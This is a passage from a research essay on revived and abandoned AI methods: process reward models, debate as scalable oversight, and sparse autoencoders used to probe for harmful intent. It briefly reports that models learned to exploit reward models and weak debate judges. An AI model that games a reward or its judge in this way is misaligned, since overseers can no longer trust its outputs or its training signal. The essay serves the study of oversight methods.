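A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clear advantage for feedback on individual steps. They generated up to 1,860 solutions to each competition-style problem and used a reward model to choose one. A reward model trained on step labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers. They noted that they had used a more capable base model, far more human feedback and harder problems than Uesato and colleagues.

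In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*, a report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, listed process rewards among the company's unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge automatically whether a step was right. The model also learned to exploit the reward model. DeepSeek still considered process rewards useful for choosing among finished answers, but not worth the extra computing in large-scale reinforcement learning. It added that its failure did not mean the approach could not work.

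| Study | Task | Use of step feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Grade-school problems | Training and choosing answers | Similar answers, sounder reasoning |
| Lightman and colleagues | Competition-style problems | Choosing among up to 1,860 solutions | 78.2% correct, against 72.4% |
| DeepSeek | Large-scale training in reasoning | Reward during reinforcement learning | Not worth the extra cost |

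The three results are compatible, because the effect of step feedback can depend on the task, the model and how researchers use the feedback. Step labels plausibly add more information on harder problems, because there are more places to look for the error when a wrong answer comes after twenty steps than after three. A reward model that only picks among finished solutions has limited influence, whereas in reinforcement learning the model being trained has thousands of updates in which to find the reward model's mistakes.

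Model size is a less convincing explanation. Lightman and colleagues repeated their comparison with small models pretrained with about 200 times less compute, and step feedback still worked better. Size does decide some cases, such as midtraining in the Charter experiments. But "it will work in a bigger model" is an easy excuse for any failed method, and it is more credible if the effect already grows between two tested sizes.

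DeepSeek later returned to rewarding reasoning. Its *DeepSeekMath-V2* report of November 2025 describes a model that grades the rigor of a whole proof, and the company used those grades as rewards to train a second model to write proofs. The resulting system reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The usual outcome reward was not available because a proof has no final answer to check. Going into 2026, checking answers was the simpler choice wherever a computer could do it reliably, and there was a strong case for grading the reasoning where it could not. The original method, which scored every step separately during large-scale reinforcement learning, had not had comparable success.

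### Why these stories give no revival rate

People write histories of the methods that were revived and forget the rest, so these cases don't show that a failed method usually deserves another chance. Five revivals would be a 50% rate if researchers had abandoned ten methods and a 0.5% rate if they had abandoned a thousand, and the histories would be the same either way.

A list chosen to contain only revivals tells us almost nothing about how often abandoned methods are revived. Its Bayes factor between a high revival rate and a low one is about 1, because the same list could be compiled at either rate, provided there were enough revivals to fill it. The list does show that revival is possible and what the faults tend to be, such as a poor learning rate, batch size or set of starting weights. Those faults are worth checking first after a failure.

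The missed clues are weaker evidence than they look, for a similar reason. In most of these cases, an earlier paper contained a hint of the solution. But methods that never recovered probably had encouraging hints too, which nobody has had a reason to collect. To learn whether such hints predict revival, someone would have to compare how often they appear for methods that were revived and methods that weren't.

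Better evidence comes from studies that start with a defined set of methods and report on all of them. Karl and colleagues cite a 2021 review that identified 2,212 studies of machine learning for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course. The reviewers examined the 62 that passed quality screening and found none of the models fit for clinical use. If the 62 are treated as a random sample of similar models, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 4.7%. The reviewers assessed the models only as published.

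Other reviews are similarly discouraging. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural-network methods from leading conferences for recommending products or films. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple methods often beat six of the seven. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) retested many proposed improvements to the transformer, the standard design for language models. Most made no meaningful difference, although some might have done better with settings tuned for them.

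These reviews measure how often claimed successes fail to hold up, not how often abandoned methods turn out to work. Measuring the second rate would require retesting a random sample of abandoned methods, each with a fixed tuning budget. If 10 out of 100 worked, the 95% interval for the revival rate would run from about 5% to 18%. Such a project used to be too expensive, but automated researchers like those of Chen and colleagues may make it affordable for methods that can be tested on small models.

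### Failures that nobody publishes

Even a random sample would have to be drawn from published work, and most failures are never published. Suppose 40 teams try a method that does nothing. On average, one of them will see a significant improvement by chance. If only that team publishes, readers find one success and no failures, and another team may try the method without knowing that 39 others got nothing from it.

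Karl and colleagues blame the habit of judging papers by whether their method beats the best existing one. They think journals and conferences publish failures of established methods more readily than failures of new ones. If so, readers seldom hear about obscure techniques that never worked. A paper showing that an abandoned method works after all is also much easier to publish than a failed attempt to revive a method that everyone had already given up on.

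One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the results. This leaves a record of experiments that later fail, and it stops people from choosing the margin or the tuning budget afterwards. Gringras's registered equivalence margin shows that it can work for safety tests. Preregistration has not caught on in machine learning, despite a workshop devoted to it, and Karl and colleagues think this is partly because the field moves fast and researchers need to change their plans. It also doesn't improve the implementation, since a team could register a learning rate that is ten times too low and follow its plan exactly.

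Venues for negative results have had mixed success. Karl and colleagues list a nearly inactive journal and two workshops, *I Can't Believe It's Not Better!* and one on negative results in language processing. They also cite an economic model in which publishing failures benefits both society and the researchers, but only when competition is not too fierce. That condition is a poor fit for companies racing to build the best AI model, since a competitor who learns what failed saves time and money.

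MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in October that *The Alignment Journal*, a new journal dedicated to alignment research, was open for submissions. It asks for more negative results, such as impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results and failed attempts at formalisation. But it wants claims that would still matter if a particular model or dataset disappeared. It rejects without review "unprincipled training techniques evaluated primarily by performance", as well as attacks and defences that do not engage with theory.

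Minsky and Papert's theorems would fit that policy well, but most failures in this field, such as a report that training on honest answers had no effect in one model, probably would not. Of the first four papers the Alignment Journal listed as under review, three are theoretical and one is a critical survey of ways to control superintelligent AI. The policy is understandable for a new journal with limited reviewing capacity, but it gives ordinary experimental failures no new place to be published.

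An easier remedy is to describe failures in papers that would appear anyway, as DeepSeek did. Its account of process rewards gave reasons for the failure and reached far more readers than a workshop paper would have, but it left out the scores, the number of configurations tried and the size of the reward model. A few lines with these details would have helped other teams judge whether process rewards had failed in a thorough search or in a handful of attempts.

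## Debate between AI systems: from null results to a condition for success

Debate, a safety technique, produced null results in two studies in 2022 and positive results in several studies over the next two years. The experiments differ in several ways, so the later successes alone do not show what went wrong in the earlier ones.

### How debate is supposed to work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two copies of a system argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less capable judge, a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Training then rewards the winner. A debater that lies gives its opponent a chance to expose the lie, so if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, the best strategy is to tell the truth.

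Most experiments skip the training and measure only whether judges choose correctly more often after a debate. The result depends on what debate is compared with. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced a baseline called consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions. This imitates a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where a model may learn to sound right whether or not it is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the judge's position also resembles that of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. But consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because a judge who always believes the adviser scores only 50%.

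### The two null results of 2022

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, the writers produced a short argument for the right answer and another for a wrong one, each with up to three quotations from the passage. Then 194 crowd workers had 90 seconds to search the passage and choose between the two answers. In one condition they saw only the passage, in another the passage and the quotations, and in the third the arguments as well.

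For about half of the questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. In two smaller groups of questions, adding the arguments lowered accuracy by 2.8 and 4.6 points. Over all the questions, the arguments lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but a reader can estimate one from the released data, which cover about 1,470 questions. Three workers judged each question in each condition, for about 4,400 judgements per condition. If the judgements were independent, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy would be about ±1.9 points. The judgements were not independent, because each worker judged many questions, but even an interval twice as wide would exclude a gain of more than about 2 points.

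The quotations also served as a positive control. They raised accuracy by about 5 points in the largest group of questions, so the test could detect a benefit of that size. It is less clear whether the workers used the arguments. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them as too misleading. But workers who reported reading the arguments were not significantly more accurate than those who ignored them, so inattention probably did not hide a large benefit.

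Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, then added a round of counter-arguments. They kept the best 16 of 32 trial judges and gave them five minutes per judgement, with the option to abstain. Judges who saw the counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When the researchers changed the payments to encourage abstaining, judges were right 64.7% of the time and wrong 13.3% with arguments, and right 66.7% and wrong 13.7% without them.

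This second null result is harder to interpret because the paper gives neither confidence intervals nor the total number of judgements. Its statistical test treats the judge as the unit of analysis, and the reported degrees of freedom imply 13 judges. If the effect of the arguments had a standard deviation of 8 points across judges, the confidence interval would extend about 5 points on either side of the observed fall of 2.6 and exclude a gain of 5 points. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval would include a gain of 6.

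The first study described its result as "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of debate and suggested that rebuttals might be necessary. The second tested one round of rebuttal and concluded in its abstract that, for reading comprehension questions, "debate is not a helpful format". Its final section leaves open whether debate could help with other tasks, such as highly technical ones. But the abstract's claim covers every form of debate about reading comprehension questions, and a test of one form with 16 judges is not enough to support it.

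### Success on the same kind of question

A year later, Michael and colleagues used questions from the same collection, QuALITY, and reported that debate worked. Most of their debaters came from New York University's debate team. The judges could see only the parts of the story that the debaters chose to quote. They could question the debaters and continue for as many rounds as they liked, though extra rounds slightly lowered their score. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The confidence interval for that difference runs from almost zero to about 20 percentage points. The researchers also added the consultancy condition partway through, when the pool of participants had changed, although a model that allowed for differences between judges still gave p = 0.049.

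The same study also found a null result when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. With only 87 debates and 76 consultancies, the confidence interval for debate's effect runs from a loss of about 14 points to a gain of about 10, so it includes an advantage as large as the one found with human debaters. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough, or that they had not tuned its prompt enough. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as the human experts did. It was also less able to mislead judges. When it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, it fooled them 13% of the time, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants. This made consultancy a stronger baseline and left less room for debate to improve on it.

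In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) put more effort into the AI debaters by tuning the prompts, generating 16 versions of each argument and using a model to select the most persuasive. The judges again saw only quotations, which a program checked against the story. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy, while AI judges reached 76% and 54%. So the GPT-4 null result does not hold for AI debaters in general, though the later study also used a newer model and more data.

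*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that training a small model to win debates against itself raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points. An earlier project had tried this kind of training without significantly improving accuracy. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge brought no improvement. The researchers compared checkpoints from the final stage of training, so their very small p-value does not measure how much a second training run might differ.

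| Study | Debaters | What judges could read | Accuracy with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Hired writers | Story, for 90 seconds | 68–72% | 72–74%, quotations alone |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Hired writers | Story, for 5 minutes | 72% | 75%, quotations alone |
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly student debaters | Quotations only | 84% | 74%, consultancy |
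| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotations only | 78% | 80%, consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Best of 16 AI arguments | Quotations only | 88% | 78%, consultancy |
| Arnesen and colleagues, AI judge | Trained 8-billion-parameter model | Quotations only | 77% | 68%, consultancy |

### Which change made the difference

Michael and colleagues name three differences that might explain why they succeeded where the 2022 studies failed: their debates had no fixed length, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not read the story. The second is a weak explanation, because Khan and colleagues later found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters.

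Extra rounds of rebuttal do not seem to matter much either, at least with AI debaters. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiments, judges were 68% accurate with ordinary consultancy and 77% accurate with debate. The researchers also tested two stronger forms of consultancy. In one, the judge assessed a separate consultant for each answer and the researchers averaged the two verdicts, which raised accuracy to 72%. In the other, the judge read both consultants' speeches side by side, although neither consultant had seen the other's, and accuracy rose to 75%. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from showing the judge both sides. One-turn debates also did as well as two-turn debates. Human debaters may be better at rebuttal, but nobody ran the same comparison with them.

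The remaining differences are the hidden story and the choice of baseline, which changed together. The 2022 studies tested whether arguments add anything to quotations when judges can also search the story, while the later studies tested whether two advisers are better than one when judges have no other source. Debate could easily pass the second test and fail the first. A condition in which judges saw both sides' quotations without arguments would have linked the two tests, but the later studies' main comparisons did not include one.

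The best evidence comes from Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They tested AI debate on nine tasks and included a comparison with judges who answered directly, without advice. Debate beat consultancy on every task. When the judge could not see the source article, debate also beat direct answering, but it did no better than giving the judge the article. On tasks with nothing hidden, such as mathematics and logic, debate had little or no advantage over direct answering. Each task had only 128 questions, so a gain of several percentage points on a single task could have gone undetected.

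Arguments about a source have still not been shown to help judges much when they can read it themselves, so in that respect the 2022 null result has held up. The later successes owe a good deal to debate's ability to show judges evidence they could not otherwise see, and some of their size comes from comparing debate with a weak baseline, consultancy. Arnesen and colleagues note that the AI judge in Khan and colleagues' study agreed with the most persuasive consultants over 90% of the time, which alone would push its accuracy in consultancy towards 50%.

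### A condition for success when nothing is hidden

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated why debate helps some judges that can see everything but not others. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles whose answers a computer can check. A proposer solves the problem, a critic of the same model type agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. This baseline is fairer than the usual one because the proposer never has to argue for an answer other than its own.

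They score judges by macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", the F1 score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the times the judge gave that verdict rightly, FP the times it gave it wrongly, and FN the times it should have given it and did not. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, so a judge that approves every solution does badly even if most solutions are correct. The table also shows how often the judge worked through the problem for itself, in a sample of cases where its verdict was right.

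| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points (95% interval) | Judge checked: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82%, 31% |
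| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67%, 53% |

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic gives the judge a "usable advantage". The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees the solution alone, and the judge must check the critic's objection rather than just summarise it. Both conditions held for the three pairings that gained from debate, and both failed for the two that did not. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better.

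These two nulls are much more informative than the GPT-4 null of 2023. Their standard errors are about 1.2 and 1.7 points, and multiplying by 2.8 gives minimum detectable effects of roughly 3.3 and 4.6 points. Both 95% intervals exclude a gain of 4 points, and both 90% intervals lie within 5 points of zero. Debate therefore made no large difference in these pairings, and a shortage of data cannot explain why they differ from the other three.

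### How well the condition holds up

Five pairings are very few to support a general rule. If the gap between critic and judge were unrelated to the outcome, the two nulls would have the two smallest gaps by luck one time in ten. Elasky and colleagues also considered the judge's raw ability and the difference between a model's skill at checking and at solving, but neither predicted the results. With three candidates, the chance that at least one would fit by luck is about 27% if they are independent. The three successful pairings are also the most capable, so the gap may reflect some broader difference. The researchers call the condition a hypothesis.

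A second experiment supports the hypothesis better because it changes the gap between judge and critic within one pairing. Elasky and colleagues kept the transcripts from the larger Qwen pairing and replaced the judge with a model as strong as the critic. The judge's score rose from 69.2 to 80.5 in consultancy, but only from 83.3 to 83.7 in debate. The gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, as the hypothesis predicts.

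The same tests show that part of the original gain came from a badly tuned baseline. The judge's prompt instructed it to distrust the proposer and make its own test of the solution. Without those instructions, the smaller judge did 8 points better in consultancy and about the same in debate, which cut the gain to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat that as the more reliable figure for this pairing. They did not repeat the test on the logic puzzles, so the gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points there could be too high for the same reason. For gpt-oss, the simpler prompt lowered every score, and debate still gave no significant gain.

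There is weaker evidence for the second part of the condition, that the judge must check the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues describe the two nulls as failures to use the critic's signal. But the critics in those pairings were no better than the judges, so even a judge that checked everything would have had little to gain. A judge could also benefit from a better critic without checking its claims, by copying its verdict. Testing whether checking matters would require pairing a clearly better critic with a judge that rarely checks.

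Rebuttals again added nothing measurable. A judge that saw only the solution and the critic's first verdict did about as well as one that read the whole debate. The result therefore supports giving a judge one independent critique, but only weakly supports the longer exchange proposed in 2018. Adding a second consultant in place of the critic brought no significant gain in one Qwen pairing and lowered the score by 5.6 points in the other.

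This condition is tentative, but it is useful because a team can check whether it holds before running a debate. The team would give the critic and the judge a few hundred problems with known answers and compare their scores. If the critic does no better than the judge, a null result is likely even if debate works elsewhere. Like a null result after a failed manipulation check, it should hardly change the team's opinion of the technique.

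### People gained and weaker AI judges mostly did not

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested human and AI judges on the same debates. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges chose an answer before and after reading. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

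The human gain is real evidence for debate without a hidden text, but the headline figures exaggerate it. Judging by the percentages, the debate group had 92 judges, whose accuracy happened to start well below 50%. People who were guessing would tend to move back towards 50% on a second try, and the group's final score of 57.6% is not significantly better than chance. A larger group that read debates before discussing them started at 52.0% and reached 63.0%. That gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.118), but a low starting point cannot explain it. The final scores for debate and consultancy differ by about 9 points, with an interval from roughly −6 to +24, so the study does not firmly establish that debate works better than consultancy for human judges.

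The AI judges gave mixed results. When the researchers did not assign them prior beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, and that of three other commercial models did not change significantly. The commercial models already answered most questions correctly, so they had little room to improve, and the gap between judge and debater was probably small. That would fit the condition proposed by Elasky and colleagues. The small open model Gemma-3-4B had much more room to improve, yet its accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, perhaps because it could not tell good arguments from bad ones. These explanations remain guesses, because Carro and colleagues did not measure how often judges checked the debaters' claims, and their debaters had to defend assigned positions.

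Debate is meant to train models, and evidence on how well it does this is only beginning to appear. Carro and colleagues cite two training studies from 2026. In one, training with a weak AI judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training reduced reward hacking compared with a standard method that uses AI feedback.

### How far the 2022 results were right

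The single-turn study correctly found that written arguments did not help hurried readers who already had the story and the relevant quotations, and its data are good enough to rule out a gain of 5 points. The two-turn study probably reached the right answer too, but on weaker evidence. The later successes do not overturn either result, because in those studies the judge could not read the story and debate was compared with a different baseline.

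The 2022 null results were wrong as a verdict on debate. About a year later, an experiment on the same collection of questions found a benefit, contradicting even the narrower claim that debate does not help with reading questions. The 2022 studies had tested one way of using debate, in which the judge had little need of the debaters. A direct retest would give all judges the story and quotations, give half of them arguments from current models as well, and test whether the arguments raise accuracy from 75% to 80%. It would need about 1,100 independent judgements per condition for 80% power.

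## Sparse autoencoders: a research tool set aside and partly rehabilitated

The choice of baseline has mattered as much for sparse autoencoders as for debate. In 2024, sparse autoencoders were one of the most popular tools for looking for human-readable concepts inside language models. In early 2025, several teams found that simpler methods did better on practical tasks, and a team at Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. Later papers argued that some of these tests had underestimated the method.

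### From activations to features

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number seldom has a clear meaning. Many researchers think the model represents each concept as a direction, or feature, which is a particular pattern across the whole list. They think these directions overlap slightly, which lets the model represent more concepts than the list has numbers.

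A sparse autoencoder is a separate, much smaller network that tries to find these directions in two steps:

z = f(W₁x + b₁), then x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The first step turns the activations x into a much longer list z, whose entries are called latents. One autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 of them. The function f sets all but a few latents to zero, leaving perhaps 80 to 320 active. The second step rebuilds the activations from the active ones. Training makes the copy x̂ more accurate while keeping the number of active latents small. Nobody specifies which concepts to look for. Afterwards, researchers usually label each latent by showing a language model the texts that activate it most. People often call the latents features too, but whether they match the model's own features is the main open question.

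The disputed results concern two uses of sparse autoencoders, probing and steering. In probing, a classifier uses the model's activations to detect something, such as a harmful request. An ordinary linear probe learns a weight for every activation from labelled examples, while an autoencoder probe learns weights for a few latents. In steering, researchers change what the model writes by adding a latent's direction to the activations. Adding too little has no effect, and the model may repeat one word if they add too much.

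### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned in March 2025 that if sparse autoencoders could ever help with ambitious tasks, they should already help with something. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, a larger chat model. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreak prompts not used in training. Some test requests only looked harmful, such as one for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

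The team expected a probe with few latents to handle unfamiliar requests better because it would pick up fewer coincidental patterns, but such probes did worse than a linear probe. The linear probe had a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. The best single latent could not even fit the training data, and probes with about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

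A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar requests than one trained on the original activations. Part of the fault therefore lay in the autoencoder. Its reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information, and no choice of latents could have fully restored it.

However, the linear probe scored 0.999, which left no meaningful room for an autoencoder to do better. Inspecting the autoencoder's latents also helped the team improve the linear probe's training data. The team noticed that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and it removed this clue. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to treat the absence of a question as a sign of harm.

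Smith and colleagues could not tell why the autoencoders did worse. The model might not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do poorly. Or the model might represent it that way, but the autoencoder had learned the concepts badly. In hindsight, the team was no longer sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on this task.

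### Probing under difficult conditions

A month earlier, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had tested probes on 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline came from the front page. They imagined a practitioner who picks whichever of five ordinary methods does best on validation data. Then they checked whether adding autoencoder probes to the choices improved the practitioner's results on separate test data.

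Under normal conditions, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than without that option. The researchers had expected autoencoders to be more useful when ordinary probes struggle, so they also tried training sets with as few as two examples and sets with very unequal class sizes. The practitioner then chose autoencoder probes on up to 40 tasks, but they brought no meaningful improvement. They also did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear probe, when the researchers corrupted some training labels and when they changed the kind of text. The evidence from changing the text is weaker because that test used only eight datasets.

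The ordinary methods were tuned more in one respect, since there were five of them with ten settings each, while the autoencoder probes used only logistic regression. But the researchers tried probes from many autoencoders and kept those with the best average scores on the test data, which if anything favours the autoencoders. Using five ordinary methods is also fair when the question is what autoencoders add to the tools people already have.

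In a later post, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels describe how early successes shrank when they improved the baseline. Their first probes used only the last token of a text, and the autoencoder probes beat the baseline on 2.2% of datasets. When the autoencoder probes could use every token, they won on 19.6%. When the baseline could too, their share fell to 8.7%. Kantamneni and Engels write that they had wanted autoencoders to win, so they are unlikely to have neglected the method.

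### AxBench and the first reply

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering a model towards a given concept. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them made the score zero. Asking the model to include the concept did far better than any autoencoder.

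Four months later, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the benchmark had used the wrong latents. Labels usually describe the text that activates a latent, but a latent that detects a concept may not make the model write about it. Their explanation fits AxBench's finding that using labelled examples to choose latents hardly changed the steering scores.

Their remedy is an output score. They list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction most promotes, amplify the latent while the model continues a neutral phrase, and measure how much more probable the leading token on that list becomes, adjusting for its rank. They drop latents with low scores from the test. The table gives results for two layers of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

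| Method | Source of the score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | AxBench | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoRA | AxBench | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from examples | AxBench | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Autoencoder | AxBench | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Autoencoder, all latents | Arad and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Autoencoder, high output scores only | Arad and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.47 |

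Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but their selection rule accounts for only part of it. Their rerun without selection already scored higher than AxBench had reported, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the automated judge is unstable. Selection contributed about 70% of the gain at layer 20 but only about a quarter at layer 31.

The autoencoders had an advantage in the choice of concepts, because their scores of 0.55 and 0.47 are averages over latents that passed the filter, while the scores for prompting and LoRA cover all of the benchmark's concepts. They had no advantage in labelled data, since the output score needs none. If the volcano latent fails the filter, someone who wants the model to write about volcanoes gets a useful warning but no help in making it do so. A fairer comparison would score every method on the concepts that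 pass the filter and report how many concepts remain.

The general explanation has held up better than the exact numbers. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders and found only a weak link between how easy their latents were to interpret and how well they steered the model (a rank correlation of 0.30). Selecting latents by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token gave steering scores 52% higher than selecting them by output score. Part of that gain may be a winner's curse, because the researchers compared several groups of latents and kept the best one for each autoencoder. Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* likewise reports that a latent's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer.

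### The second reply and its labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blamed the labels as well as the choice of latents. AxBench took latents that already had automatic labels and tested whether they steered the model towards the labelled concept. If a label is wrong, the autoencoder fails because its latent doesn't match the concept being tested. Prompting is unaffected because it uses the label's words directly.

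They therefore used human-written labels from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag. They kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs for each forum. On several forums, the steering scores roughly matched AxBench's figure for LoRA. Random latents with their original labels scored about as badly as AxBench had reported, so the result does not seem to come from a more generous test.

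This method had more help than the one in AxBench. It used thousands of human tags and kept only the best matches, so again the latents determined which concepts were included. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength for each latent using 15 instructions, compared with five in AxBench. They believe that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues chose a strength for each concept, so the difference in tuning is smaller than Jørgensen and Hansen suggest. They guarded against overfitting by developing the method on one layer and seven forums, then testing it on another layer and four more forums.

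The comparison with LoRA is the weakest part of the paper. It shows a near-tie, but the LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts, and nobody reran LoRA on the new ones. Prompting scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, probably because simple tags are easier to follow. LoRA might have improved too, so the near-tie is unproven.

The comparison with prompting is fairer because both methods used the same tags. Prompting still scored higher overall, but the gap mostly closed when the researchers looked only at whether the text included the concept. The latents could therefore introduce the right topic, and most of the remaining gap probably comes from text that was less fluent or did not follow the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call this kind of steering "controlled damage" to the model and doubt its value in products.

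### Failing and losing to a cheaper method

These studies mostly show that autoencoders perform worse than simpler methods, not that they do not work. Probes with 20 latents did detect harmful intent, and selected latents did steer the model. But a company that needs a monitor for harmful requests has no reason to train an autoencoder for it, because a linear probe is cheaper and more accurate.

Losing to the linear probe is much weaker evidence about whether autoencoders find the concepts that a model uses. The probe learned from thousands of examples of exactly what it had to detect, whereas the autoencoder learned its latents without any information about the task. Even an autoencoder that found every concept the model uses could therefore do worse than the probe.

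The opposite mistake is to treat a win over a weak baseline as proof that autoencoders find real features. To test whether they do, researchers need data whose features they already know.

### Tests with known answers

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made such data by drawing 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and adding about 20 of them together to make each artificial activation. They then trained four common types of autoencoder, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct number active at a time, and counted how many of the true directions each one learned.

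When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, called TopK, recovered 43%. Yet all four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, which researchers would normally take as a good sign.

Failing the synthetic test is more informative than failing another practical task because it rules out several other explanations. The researchers know that the features exist, that they are directions, and what each one is. Suppose, for illustration, that a good autoencoder would beat a linear probe on 30% of practical tasks and a bad one on 5%. A loss is then only about 1.4 times (0.95/0.70) as probable if the autoencoder is bad. If a good autoencoder would pass the synthetic test 90% of the time and a bad one 5%, a failure is 9.5 times as probable if the autoencoder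 is bad. Four independent losses on practical tasks would together be only about 3.4 times as probable if the autoencoder is bad.

The real losses were not fully independent either. The Google DeepMind test, AxBench and most of the work by Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders released by Google DeepMind, so a flaw in how the company trained them could have affected all three. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main results with a different set for a Llama model, and Smith and colleagues retrained some of their autoencoders, so a shared flaw does not fully explain the losses.

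The synthetic test also included something close to a positive control. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another type, BatchTopK, recovered three of the 3,200. The task was therefore possible, and the type of autoencoder made the difference. This result is evidence against particular implementations and against judging autoencoders by how well they copy activations, but not against the technique.

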